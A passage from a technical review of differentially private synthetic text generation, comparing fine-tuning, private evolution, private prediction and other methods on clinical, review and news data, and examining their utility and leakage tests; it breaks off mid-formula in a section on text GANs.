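Ramesh and colleagues used Yue and colleagues' method with a newer model, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on MIMIC-III notes of up to 1,024 tokens, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 8 for each note. The conditioning prefix gave the diagnosis, its ICD code and the patient's sex and ethnicity. Like Yue and colleagues, they sampled prefixes for generation using the exact proportions in the real data, which the stated ε doesn't cover.

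They then trained a classifier to predict which of the 3, 5 or 10 most common codes applied to a note. The table shows two F1 scores for each case. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes dominate it, while macro-F1 gives every code equal weight.

| Training notes | 3 codes, micro / macro | 5 codes, micro / macro | 10 codes, micro / macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
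| Synthetic, no DP | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.40 |

The classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.05 lower with private synthetic notes than with real ones when there were three codes, but 0.27 lower when there were ten. Privacy caused most of that larger drop. The ten codes were the most common of more than 5,000, so the results for rare diseases would probably be much worse.

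Some of the loss might be avoidable, because the training run was short. It made three passes over 44,215 notes in batches of 1,024, or about 130 updates. Kurakin and colleagues improved their results by training for longer with larger batches.

A US county also gave Ramesh and colleagues access to a large set of caseworkers' notes on families involved with child protective services. Researchers in this field rarely get so much sensitive text with the names still in it. A classifier sorted the notes into five administrative categories. Its F1 score was 0.86 with real notes, 0.80 with synthetic notes generated without differential privacy, and 0.69 at ε = 8 and 0.65 at ε = 4 with private synthetic notes. The link between a note's wording and its category is subtle, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the generator often missed it even before the privacy noise made it harder to learn.

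Another test was coreference resolution, which means working out that "Mrs Jones", "the patient" and "she" are the same person. It depends on whether a note refers to people and things consistently from one sentence to the next. An existing model labelled the references in both the real and the synthetic notes, and a second model was trained on these labels. On hospital notes, the second model scored 0.55 when trained on real text and 0.44 when trained on synthetic text, whether the text was generated without DP or at ε = 8. The synthetic text was already so incoherent without DP that adding it did not lower the score further.

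*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) later packaged these tests as a free toolkit. Its results for the ten diagnosis codes are the same as those from 2024, so they aren't independent confirmation. Its coreference scores were slightly higher, at 0.48 without DP and 0.49 at ε = 8.

### Who loses most

The ten-code classifier worked better for some ethnic groups than for others. When it was trained on real notes, the share of true diagnoses it found differed by 20 percentage points between the best and worst groups. The gap was 23 points with synthetic notes and 30 points with private synthetic notes. The gap between men and women never exceeded 4 points.

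The more likely explanation is that the synthetic notes about small groups were worse, because the generator had seen fewer examples of them. Private training is unlikely to have produced too few of these notes, since the prefixes fixed each group's share.

The gap could also have causes other than privacy. Ramesh and colleagues generated notes without a formal privacy guarantee by showing BioMistral-7B, a medical language model, a few real notes in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and the gap was still 29 points. Any generator that captures the diagnoses poorly may widen the gap.

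### Small medical collections

Two related benchmarks tested private generation on harder text than film reviews. Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, used three medical collections:

- N2C2'08 has 620 discharge summaries, labelled for obesity and related diseases.
- PsyTAR has 5,102 short social media posts about the side effects of drugs.
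- HoC has 10,301 short texts from cancer research, labelled by the biological process they describe.

*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) added 4,971 discharge summaries from MIMIC, with the diagnosis codes merged into 21 broad groups. Both benchmarks include the score from always giving the most common answer, a baseline that many earlier studies lack. The table shows micro-F1 in per cent from the larger benchmark, with one classifier per collection. The generator is a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The last column gives the best of four private methods, picked after the results were known, which overstates how well these methods perform.

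| Collection | Most common answer | Real text | Fine-tuned, no DP | Fine-tuned, ε = 4 | Best method, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 52.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |
| N2C2'08 | 53.2 | 87.4 | 75.5 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| PsyTAR | 41.8 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 61.3 |
| HoC | 9.1 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 30.6 |

Text from private fine-tuning kept about 46% of the real notes' advantage over the simple guess on MIMIC, and between 3% and 12% on the other three collections. A score of 55 on N2C2'08 is only two points higher than that of a program that ignores the text.

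Private synthetic text can lose medical detail, as an example from the 2025 evaluation shows. One real post from PsyTAR reads "Almost no libido at all, Utterly useless." Private fine-tuning at ε = 0.5 produced "I have had a few side effects." The generated post has the right label, length and tone, but it doesn't name any side effect.

These collections are probably too small for the method to work well. The results give a small clinic good reason to be cautious, but they don't show what a hospital with 100,000 notes could expect. In a separate comparison on PsyTAR at ε = 4, increasing the generator from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised the score from 33.9 to 41.6, which was still no better than the simple guess.

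Even restricted text can turn up in pretraining data. PsyTAR is available only under a data-use agreement, yet 9.5% of its posts appear in a large public web collection. For HoC, *SYNBENCH* could measure how such overlap affects synthetic text by using OLMo-2, whose pretraining data are public. The synthetic text was more useful when more of the private texts were in OLMo-2's pretraining data, though the gain was at most 3.4%.

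### Building a note from its medical terms

Wu and colleagues wanted to generate complete discharge summaries, which they say nobody had done under DP before. Their method, Term2Note, writes a note one section at a time:

1. Split each real note into up to six sections, such as the patient's history, laboratory results and medications.
2. Extract the medical terms from each section. A list might contain "diarrhea", "Clostridium difficile colitis" and "Vancomycin".
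3. Fine-tune a small model with DP to write a section from its list of terms and the sections before it.
4. To generate a note, take the term lists from a real note that was not used for training. Turn each list into an embedding, add noise, and have another model write a new list from the result.
5. Write several versions of the note from the new lists, and keep the one that a medical language model finds most probable.

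Step 3 has a privacy budget of ε_n, and step 4 has a budget of ε_t. In the experiments, step 3 used 122,202 notes from MIMIC-IV and step 4 used 204 others. Removing one note affects only one of these steps, so the overall ε is the larger of the two budgets instead of their sum. This applies only to individual notes, since a patient may have notes in both sets. Wu and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee per patient.

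Some of Wu and colleagues' experiments with Term2Note skip the noise in step 4 and generate text from the exact terms of a real note. These experiments have no overall privacy guarantee, even where the paper lists them under ε = 8. The guarantee is also incomplete for the two methods they compared with Term2Note, Yue and colleagues' recipe and AUG-PE (a form of private evolution), because both use the real diagnosis codes.

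Writing in sections makes the notes look more real. With both privacy budgets at 8, Term2Note's MAUVE score was 0.37, compared with 0.02 for Yue and colleagues' recipe and 0.01 for AUG-PE. The recipe's notes were often only about 500 tokens long. In a version of Term2Note that used the exact terms, the MAUVE score fell from 0.53 to 0.02 when Wu and colleagues had it write each note in one go instead of section by section.

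Three doctors compared pairs of notes, with the synthetic ones generated at ε = 8, and chose the clinically better note in each pair. Across 412 comparisons, notes from the two versions of Term2Note won 52% and 54% of their comparisons, and AUG-PE's won 12%. If each kind of note appeared equally often, the win rates must average 50%, so the real notes probably won about 80% of theirs. The doctors therefore judged Term2Note's notes much better than AUG-PE's, but usually preferred the real notes.

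Two doctors also each checked 20 synthetic notes generated at ε = 5 for errors. One found no clinical problem in 45% of them. The other, who read different notes, reported more errors of substance, including faulty reasoning and a note that called omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, an antibiotic. Such mistakes would be expected if private training teaches a model the form of a note better than its facts.

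### Does Term2Note really match real notes?

Wu and colleagues report that models trained on Term2Note's output perform about as well as models trained on real notes. This seems to contradict the results from Ramesh and colleagues and from *SYNBENCH*, even though *SYNBENCH* shares several authors with the Term2Note paper. The table gives micro-F1, in per cent, for the three diagnosis tests.

| | Ramesh and colleagues | *SYNBENCH*, MIMIC | Term2Note |
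|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes available | 44,215 | 4,971 | 122,406 |
| Labels | 10 common codes | 21 broad groups | 20 broad groups |
| Notes for training the classifier | about 28,000 | under 5,000 | about 163 |
| Score with real notes | 70 | 76 | 57 |
| Score with private notes | 54 (ε = 8) | 64 (ε = 4) | 52 (ε = 8) |

Term2Note's generator had more real text to learn from than the others, which may have helped. But the gap is small mainly because the classifier trained on real notes performed so badly. It had only about 163 notes to train on, too few to learn much from however good they were, because Wu and colleagues used just the 204 held-out notes and kept a fifth of those for testing each time.

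The simple guess may explain most of the remaining score, since it gets 52.5 on *SYNBENCH*'s similar task. Wu and colleagues report no such baseline, and their notes and labels are not identical to *SYNBENCH*'s, but a score of 52 could well mean that the classifier has learned only which diagnoses are common.

The AUC also supports this reading. Averaged over all diagnoses, it was 0.59 for the classifier trained on real notes, and 0.50 or 0.51 for those trained on fully private notes at ε = 2, 5 and 8. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so on average the classifiers trained on private notes identified diagnoses about as well as random guessing.

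The noise added to the terms probably breaks the link between the synthetic note and the original diagnosis. In one example from the paper, a list of five terms included "Laparoscopic" and "incisions". After step 4, the list had 27 terms, including "chronic low back pain" and "anticoagulation", and only "discharge" remained from the original five. A note written from such a list may read well but has little to do with the original diagnosis. If the classifier's labels were the original notes' codes, as the design suggests, it learned from notes with more or less random labels. The codes would then also need their own privacy budget.

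This would also explain why stricter privacy did no harm. The micro-F1 score was 50 with no privacy, 52 with both privacy budgets at 8, 55 at 5 and 52 at 2. Wu and colleagues attribute the instability to having too few examples of some labels. Because the score was higher at ε = 5 than with no privacy, this test cannot measure how much privacy reduces performance.

Synthetic notes did worse in a larger test in the same paper. Wu and colleagues trained a model on more than 36,000 notes to summarise a patient's hospital stay. They scored it with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the one the doctor wrote. The score was 27.3 with real notes, 13.1 with non-private synthetic notes and 15.7 with private synthetic notes at ε = 8. The score with private notes was therefore more than 40% lower than with real notes, though other measures showed smaller losses. Most of the loss came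 from the generator rather than from privacy, as in Ramesh and colleagues' coreference test.

The size of the test explains most of the disagreement. Private synthetic notes carry enough information to separate a few common diagnoses, but no study has shown that they can replace real notes for much finer distinctions. Term2Note's main advance is in the length and structure of the notes.

### Did the private notes leak?

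Ramesh and colleagues also concluded, in disagreement with earlier work, that DP leaves a "substantial risk of data leakage". They searched for names and other identifying details from the real notes, and counted how many phrases of up to four words around these details appeared in both the real and the synthetic text. Yue and colleagues had searched for planted details instead, and found none in private synthetic reviews.

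| | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 16,271 | 10,312 | 8,934 |
| Child protection notes | 4,970 | 1,555 | 1,434 |

The ten thousand matches in the private notes are only about 0.35% of the 2.9 million such phrases in the real hospital notes. By the toolkit's count, 3.8% of the distinct identifying details in the hospital notes reappeared at ε = 8, compared with 4.8% without DP.

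MIMIC's editors had already replaced the identifying details in the hospital notes with placeholders, such as "Hospital1 18". Ramesh and colleagues point out that "hospital" and the numbers occur throughout the collection, so the generator can learn them separately and combine them. A placeholder that appears in both the real and synthetic notes may therefore reveal nothing about any patient.

The counts also lack a control group like the one in Amin and colleagues' audit. Running the same search on hospital notes held back from training would show how many of the 10,312 matches would have happened anyway. Halving ε from 8 to 4 removed only 13% of the matches, which suggests that many would have. The drop should have been larger if the matches came mainly from details in single notes.

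Ramesh and colleagues' canary test supports the same conclusion. They planted four invented details, called canaries, in the hospital notes and ranked each by probability among 10,000 alternatives, as Yue and colleagues had done. The table gives the ranks, where 1 is the most probable.

| Planted detail | No DP, 1 copy | No DP, 100 copies | ε = 8, 1 copy | ε = 8, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
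| Name | 6,037 | 4,628 | 3,383 | 3,356 |
| Address | 3,348 | 5 | 4,081 | 3,967 |
| Phone number | 1,084 | 1 | 838 | 818 |
| Email address | 1,941 | 1 | 1,457 | 1,410 |

Some details ranked closer to the top with DP than without it, which Ramesh and colleagues saw as a warning sign. But a rank depends heavily on the alternatives, and a phone number can rank 838th just because it looks more ordinary than most. The change in a detail's rank from 1 copy to 100 is more informative. Three of the four details jumped to or near the top without DP, while all four barely moved with it, so the model trained with DP learned almost nothing from the 99 extra copies.

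Wu and colleagues got a similar result with Term2Note. They planted five details 100 times each. Three appeared in the synthetic notes generated without DP, and none appeared in those generated at ε = 8. Both experiments are small, but their results agree with Yue and colleagues' results on reviews.

The child protection notes are a more serious concern, because the names in them are real. Ramesh and colleagues followed eight of these names, and most, but not all, appeared less often in the private text than in the real notes. Some matches must be harmless, since many people share a first name. But the privacy guarantee covers only one note at a time, and a family's case can include dozens. A child named in 20 notes has a guarantee of ε = 160, which is so weak that the generator could reproduce the child's name without violating it.

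*SYNBENCH* tested for leaks with a membership inference attack similar to the one by Meeus and colleagues, but targeting unusual real records instead of canaries. On PsyTAR, the attack reached an AUC of 0.58 at ε = 0.5 and 0.39 at ε = 4. An AUC of 0.39 is worse than guessing, which suggests that chance alone can move the result by about 0.1. The attack used about 100 synthetic datasets per setting, half of them made with the target record, so an AUC of 0.58 is not clear evidence of a leak. It is also below the limit of 0.62 for ε = 0.5.

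At some false positive rates, the attack did slightly better than the guarantee permits. This is probably due to chance, since it happens over narrow ranges where only a few records decide the result. *SYNBENCH* suggests that the generator may have seen the records in pretraining, but that can't be the reason, because a coin toss decided whether each target went into the private data, and the pretrained model was the same either way.

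None of these experiments shows that the DP guarantee failed. But in all the recent studies, the guarantee covers a single record rather than all of a patient's records. Protecting each patient at the same ε would require more noise, and the synthetic notes have already lost much of their detail at ε = 8 per note.

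## Are there better ways to make private text than fine-tuning on it?

DP fine-tuning only works on a model whose weights the data holder can change. The developers of the strongest language models mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but Xie, Lin and colleagues knew of none that offered DP-SGD when they wrote *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024).

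Even with open weights, private fine-tuning can take a lot of compute. Xie and colleagues (not the team behind DPGAN) used 1,764 GPU-hours to privately fine-tune GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, on Yelp reviews. The method also needs many records, and the training program has to read the private text directly. Xu and colleagues point out that some data owners cannot allow this access. Several newer methods avoid one or more of these requirements.

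### Private evolution

Private evolution leaves the language model unchanged and uses the private records only to choose among its drafts. It began as a method for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. For restaurant reviews, it works as follows:

1. **Write drafts.** The data holder prompts a language model for restaurant reviews, with a random keyword such as "steakhouse" in each prompt to make the drafts more varied.
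2. **Vote.** Each private review casts one vote, for the draft with the closest embedding.
3. **Add noise.** The program adds Gaussian noise to every draft's total.
4. **Select.** It keeps the drafts with the highest noisy totals.
5. **Rewrite.** The language model paraphrases each selected draft, or fills in words that the program has blanked out. The new versions join the selected drafts in the next vote.

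After the last round, the selected drafts become the synthetic dataset. Suppose 100 private reviews vote on four drafts, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10:

| Draft | Votes | Noise | Noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crisp pizza and quick service" | 46 | −4 | 42 |
| "We waited an hour for cold soup" | 31 | +6 | 37 |
| "Lovely terrace, but pricey wine" | 20 | −9 | 11 |
| "The chef juggles flaming torches" | 3 | +11 | 14 |

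If the program keeps two drafts, the noise doesn't change which ones it keeps. If it keeps three, the noise makes it keep the draft with the juggling chef instead of the one with the terrace. Each private review changes one total by one in each round, so ten rounds with this much noise have a combined ε of about 1.2 at δ = 0.00001.

The votes become less informative when there are many drafts. One of the collections holds 8,396 peer reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2023. With GPT-2 as the generator, Xie and colleagues kept 2,000 drafts per round and generated six new versions of each, so each round had 14,000 drafts but only 8,396 votes. At a strict ε, noise determines most of the selection unless the votes concentrate on a few drafts.

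The original image method drew drafts at random in proportion to their votes, which produced many duplicates. It then rewrote every draft it drew. Aug-PE instead selects the drafts with the most votes and keeps them unchanged. With GPT-2 and no noise, these changes raised the accuracy of a Yelp star-rating classifier from 44.9% to 67.5%.

### Did the votes or the model do the work?

Xie and colleagues compared Aug-PE with private fine-tuning on Yelp, the peer reviews and PubMed's medical abstracts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For PubMed, accuracy is the share of next words that BERT-small predicts correctly.

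| Training text | Yelp stars | Yelp business type | Peer reviews, research area | Peer reviews, recommendation | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned at ε = 1 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, Aug-PE at ε = 1 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 38.1 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5, Aug-PE at ε = 1 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5, first drafts, no private data | 62.3 | 73.7 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
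| All the real text, no DP | 76.0 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 47.6 |

With the same generator, fine-tuning did clearly better than Aug-PE on Yelp stars and PubMed, and the two scored about the same elsewhere. (A score of 32.0 on recommendations means only that the classifier always gave the most common answer.) Aug-PE did better on PubMed and the peer reviews when it used GPT-3.5, which the researchers could not fine-tune privately.

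Most of that advantage came from GPT-3.5 rather than from the private records. The drafts it wrote before any vote were already more useful on PubMed than text from the fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. The votes added only half a point on PubMed and about one point on recommendations. They helped more with research area, where they raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and with Yelp stars.

The results therefore show that a strong model with a little private guidance can beat a weak model with private training, but not which method a data holder should use on an equally strong open model. Xie and colleagues ran Aug-PE with five newer open models, including LLaMA-2, but did not fine-tune any of them privately.

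Aug-PE used much less compute than fine-tuning. Producing 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large took 27 or 139 GPU-hours with Aug-PE, depending on the number of rewrites, and 1,771 with fine-tuning. But generating the reviews took only seven of those 1,771 hours, so the fine-tuned model could produce a second batch with little extra compute.

### Private prediction

Private prediction puts the private texts in prompts and applies the privacy protection as the model produces each token. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) divides the records into batches of, for example, 250. Each record goes into its own prompt, with a request for a similar text. The model uses all 250 prompts to write one new text. At each step, it scores every possible next token once per prompt, and the program averages the 250 sets of scores and draws one token.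 The program adds that token to all the prompts and repeats the process.

Before averaging, the program clips the scores to between −c and c. Suppose c is 10 and one prompt gives three tokens scores of 14, 11 and −9. The program first shifts all three down by 4 so that the highest is 10, giving 10, 7 and −13, and then raises the last to −10. The shift alone doesn't change the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between scores.

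One record can now change any average score by at most 10/250 = 0.04. The program draws each token with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. Ordinary language models sample this way too. This method is also a standard DP tool called the exponential mechanism, so the program doesn't need to add noise to the scores. At τ = 2, one record can change a token's probability by a factor of at most e^0.04, so one token has an ε of at most 0.04.

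The losses add up over the text. If a batch of s records produces r tokens, Amin and colleagues prove that

ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)), with ρ = (r/2) · (c/(sτ))².

With the settings above and δ = 0.000001, generating a 200-token text gives ρ = 0.04 and ε of about 1.5. Generating a second text from the same batch raises ε, whereas a privately fine-tuned model can generate more texts without raising it. Privacy loss does not add up across batches because each record belongs to only one batch.

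At ε = 10, the formula allows about 6,800 tokens per batch. A collection of 1,000 records has four batches, enough for roughly 135 texts of 200 tokens. At the ordinary temperature of 1, which distorts the model's choices less, this falls to 34 texts. The survey by Ponomareva and colleagues gives a similar estimate, about 25.

Larger batches yield more text, because the number of tokens a batch can produce grows with the square of its size. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches but quadruples the tokens from each, so the total doubles. Each token then takes twice as much computation. Large collections leave the most room for larger batches. Amin and colleagues generated up to 200,000 reviews from 560,000 Yelp reviews at ε = 10. They generated 2,500 from 25,000 film reviews at ε = 1. Earlier private prediction methods had produced fewer than ten texts at reasonable values of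 ε.

Some tokens don't need private data. The program can run an additional, public prompt that contains no private records and compare its probabilities with the private average. When the two are close, it draws the token from the public prompt. The program adds noise to the comparison to protect the private records, and uses up privacy budget only when the two differ. This method works especially well for structured data, where brackets and field names are easy to predict. On database records about films at ε = 1, it raised the output from 94 records to 893, and the share with a valid format from 74% to 93%.

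Amin and colleagues first used the synthetic texts as examples in another model's prompt. Without examples, that model classified 24.8% of news articles correctly. Its accuracy rose to 75.3% with four real examples, 78.7% with 64 synthetic examples at ε = 1, and 84.7% with 64 real examples.

The best private fine-tuning still produced better data for training a classifier than private prediction did. The fine-tuning results are Kurakin and colleagues' published ones, which are a well-tuned baseline. Part of the gap may come from model size, because their generator had 8 billion parameters and Amin and colleagues' had 2 billion. With only 1,024 news articles, private prediction produced more useful prompt examples than fine-tuning did.

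Private prediction is poorly suited to closed models because it needs the model's scores for all tokens. By the time of the study, OpenAI's API returned only five, down from 100. A hospital using a closed model would also have to send its notes to the model's owner in its prompts. In practice, the method suits open models that the data holder can run but cannot afford to train.

### Training on noisy scores

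Xu and colleagues' DP-RFT changes the model's weights without showing it any private text. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well.

The model writes a batch of 128 texts from public prompts. A separate program uses embeddings to measure how similar each text is to every private document. Aug-PE records only which text is closest to each private document, while this method uses the similarity scores for all 128, which also show how much better one text is than another. The program caps each score, adds up the scores for each text, adds noise and divides by the number of private documents. Training uses only these noisy averages and runs for 100 or 200 steps.

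The method depends heavily on the size of the collection because it divides by the number of documents. On PubMed, with 75,316 abstracts, the noise on each average at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.003. On a collection of 725 meeting transcripts, it is about 0.37, as large as a typical similarity score. Each score then carries little information, but training can still pick up a trend because it averages over thousands of them.

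A model can also learn to get higher scores from the embedding program without writing better text. To prevent this, a second language model, which uses no private data, checks whether each text follows its prompt, and texts that fail get a score of zero. Without this check, synthetic PubMed abstracts looked more similar to the real ones but were worse for training other models.

The table shows how many next tokens GPT-2 predicted correctly, in per cent, after training on each kind of text at ε = 1.

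| Training text | PubMed | BBC news | Chatbot logs | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no private data | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| Aug-PE | 34.6 | 32.3 | 43.5 | 34.0 |
| DP-RFT | 36.8 | 33.9 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
| Real text, direct private training | 41.6 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.1 |

DP-RFT beat Aug-PE on three of the four collections. On BBC news, Aug-PE made the text less useful than the model's first attempts, and DP-RFT gained only 0.4 points. On the chatbot logs, Aug-PE took 100 GPU-hours for 2,000 texts, compared with about 41 for DP-RFT.

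These experiments include no generator fine-tuned with DP-SGD, so they cannot show that DP-RFT is better than that usual method. The one baseline that uses DP-SGD trains the final model directly on real text. Xu and colleagues mostly gave it only 2,000 records, while the ratings used to train DP-RFT came from the whole collection. On PubMed, direct private training of BERT-small scored 6% with the smaller sample but 17.6% with all 75,316 abstracts, ahead of DP-RFT's 16.8%. Xu and colleagues also trained only BERT-small's output layer, apparently in batches of 32, which is far too small for DP-SGD to work well. On the chatbot logs and the meetings, DP-RFT beat direct private training of BERT-small even when BERT-small trained on all the data.

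### Writing towards a noisy average

Two other methods from 2026 condense the private collection into a few noisy averages and then generate text to match them.

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* sorts the embeddings of the private texts into about 100 groups with a DP clustering program, which adds noise to each group's average. A diffusion language model then writes texts with embeddings close to these averages. This kind of model fills in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the program draws 640 ways of filling the blanks, keeps 32 that are likely and varied, and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the target. It then blanks out the words that help the match least and those the model predicted with the least confidence, and fills the blanks again.

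The paper tests all methods on the same two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, at ε = 1. The scores are macro-F1 for predicting the ratings in ICLR 2026 peer reviews and next-word accuracy on PubMed, both in per cent.

| Method | Reviews, LLaDA | Reviews, Dream | PubMed, LLaDA | PubMed, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evolution | 13.3 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| DP fine-tuning with LoRA | 20.1 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
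| Guided diffusion | 24.9 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

The lead of more than seven points over fine-tuning, measured on PubMed, is probably due to a poor baseline. When the same LoRA method ran on Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell slightly as ε rose from 1 to 4, although a higher ε means less noise and should help. Xie and colleagues got 31.1% by fully fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, and the lead over that result is only 1.6 points. Tan and colleagues reported 36.8% on PubMed abstracts at ε = 1 with a larger GPT-2, though their set-up may differ in other ways.

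The lead over private evolution also shrinks when Aug-PE uses GPT-3.5, with which it reached 32.4% accuracy. The paper instead quotes 27.9% from the earlier Aug-PE experiments, which matches the result for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2022.

The paper also describes its result as close to the 34.6% for real text. That figure is for PubMed abstracts, not the peer reviews, and it matches the score Xie and colleagues reported for a sample of only 2,000 real abstracts. The full set of abstracts gave 47.6%.

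The paper also does not test text that the diffusion models generate without private guidance. GPT-3.5's unguided drafts scored 31.9% on PubMed, so an unguided diffusion model might also do well. The reviews are better evidence because they appeared after the models' release. On the reviews, guided diffusion beat fine-tuning for one model and roughly tied for the other.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses noisy averages for text that never leaves people's devices. Each device embeds its own text, shortens the embedding to 20 numbers and finds which cell of a random grid it falls in. A random share of the devices send encrypted reports of their cells, and a server drops every cell with too few reports. The devices in the remaining cells then send their embeddings, with noise, in two encrypted halves to two separate servers.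 The servers can compute each cell's average but can't read any single embedding. A public program called vec2text turns each average into text, and GPT-2 paraphrases it.

Texts in the same cell are similar, so one text can shift the cell's average only slightly, and a small amount of noise is enough to hide its effect. Dropping the rare cells also makes synthetic texts unlikely to resemble unusual private ones, which DP alone does not guarantee. However, it also removes rare subjects by design.

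At ε = 4, the synthetic texts covered 71% of the common kinds of request in a collection of chatbot instructions, compared with 60% for Aug-PE's. But they were much less useful for predicting Yelp star ratings. A classifier trained on them was right 30% to 32% of the time, compared with 49% for Aug-PE's texts, 63% for real text and 20% for guessing. Using the noisy averages directly raised accuracy to 35%.

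Even that Aug-PE baseline was weak. Bao and colleagues ran it with GPT-2 and removed the labels from its prompts, because they assume that labels are private too. Xie and colleagues kept the labels and got 66.4% with the same generator and ε. Bao and colleagues also didn't include a fine-tuning baseline. Their method's main advantage is that nobody has to collect the private texts in one place.

### When private texts are the starting point

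The method in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) starts by masking obvious personal details in a private post. A summarising model then writes several more abstract versions of the post. The method scores each version for similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and picks the version with the highest noisy score. A language model writes variations on that version, and filters remove personal details and texts that are too close to the private ones.

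The method adds noise only to the choice between versions. At ε = 1, on the 8,948 Reddit posts about financial hardship, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8, while the scores lie between 0 and 1. The choice is therefore almost random, but every version is a summary of the same private post and would not exist without it. The filter also uses the private data, because it compares the output with the private texts. The stated ε therefore does not cover the finished dataset, and the method offers no DP guarantee comparable with the others.

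Its best results come from experiments without DP. On the Reddit posts, a small model trained on text from GPT-4o-mini predicted 32.8% of next words correctly, compared with 19.9% for Aug-PE. On PubMed, the two were almost equal (36.1% and 35.8%). With DP, at ε = 1, 2 and 4, Aug-PE was more accurate with both GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft.

The fine-tuning baseline fell to about 5% at all three values of ε, which suggests it failed to train. Xie and colleagues got 29.2% on PubMed from the smallest GPT-2 at ε = 1. Membership inference attacks on the new method's output mostly did about as well as random guessing, but these results do not replace the missing privacy guarantee.

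### Choosing a method

The methods that do have a guarantee make different demands on the data holder:

| Method | Access to the model | Does the model read private text? | Privacy cost of generating more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | Weights | Yes, in training | None |
| Aug-PE | Prompts only | No | None, unless there are more votes |
| Private prediction | Scores for all tokens | Yes, in prompts | Rises with each private token |
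| DP-RFT | Weights | No | None |
| Guided diffusion | Control over each generation step | No | None |
| Bao and colleagues' method | Public vec2text model | No | None |

Ponomareva and colleagues' survey gives two rules of thumb: DP fine-tuning needs at least tens of thousands of records, and private prediction yields only a few dozen texts from a thousand records. The first rule fits the results well. Fine-tuning beat Aug-PE with the same generator on 75,316 medical abstracts, but on 8,396 peer reviews it predicted recommendations little better than always guessing the most common one. It also lost to private prediction on 1,024 news articles. On the small medical collections in *SYNBENCH*, the best of its four private methods also did far better than fine-tuning.

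Because of the second rule, private prediction is a natural choice for generating a handful of examples to put in a prompt. The rule is too pessimistic about large collections, since Amin and colleagues used private prediction to produce enough text to train a classifier. But at that size fine-tuning is usually possible too, and it produced better training data.

Aug-PE suits a data holder with access to a strong closed model that can already write well about the subject. The data holder can check this before using any privacy budget by generating drafts without private data. If the drafts are poor, Aug-PE's voting may not improve them enough, as the BBC news results show. Aug-PE also did badly on long hospital notes in Term2Note's comparison.

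The deeper limit of private evolution is that the private data does not shape the initial candidates. Amin and colleagues observe this of all methods that select from finished texts. If a new product has a fault that no candidate mentions, votes based on private complaints cannot select for it, however many complaints there are. Private prediction can in principle pick up such a fault, because the complaints are in the prompts, but only if enough prompts in a batch make the same words likely. A fine-tuned model can also learn about the fault if enough complaints mention it.

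## Do fine-tuned language models beat private GANs, and why?

Fine-tuned language models have the better published results. At ε = 1, a classifier trained on Kurakin and colleagues' synthetic film reviews lost 3.7 points of accuracy compared with one trained on real reviews. Bie and colleagues' GAN lost about 18 points on handwritten digits at the same ε. But these figures aren't directly comparable. The digit task has ten labels, while the review task has two. The language model also had 8 billion parameters and had already trained on a large collection of public text, while the GAN started from random weights. A fair comparison would give both methods the same records, ε and public data, but nobody seems to have run one for text.

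At least three differences could explain the language models' success. They are already pretrained. They train on a single likelihood objective, whereas GAN training must balance two networks. With LoRA or prompt tuning, they also train only a small share of their weights, so DP-SGD adds noise to fewer numbers. Work on non-private text GANs, private image generators and private tabular data each provides some evidence about which of these differences matter.

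### Why GANs struggle with words

A GAN's generator learns from how small changes to its output would affect the discriminator's score. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.52, the discriminator's gradient can show that 0.53 would look more real. A text generator draws each word from a set of probabilities, and a word can't be adjusted by 0.01. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn word and the discriminator's score unchanged, so no useful gradient reaches the generator's weights.

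Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round this with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a whole text, and the discriminator's probability that the text is real becomes its score. To score a single word y_t in the middle, the program completes the text N times from that word onwards and averages the results:

Q(y_t) = (1/N) · Σ D(Yⁿ),

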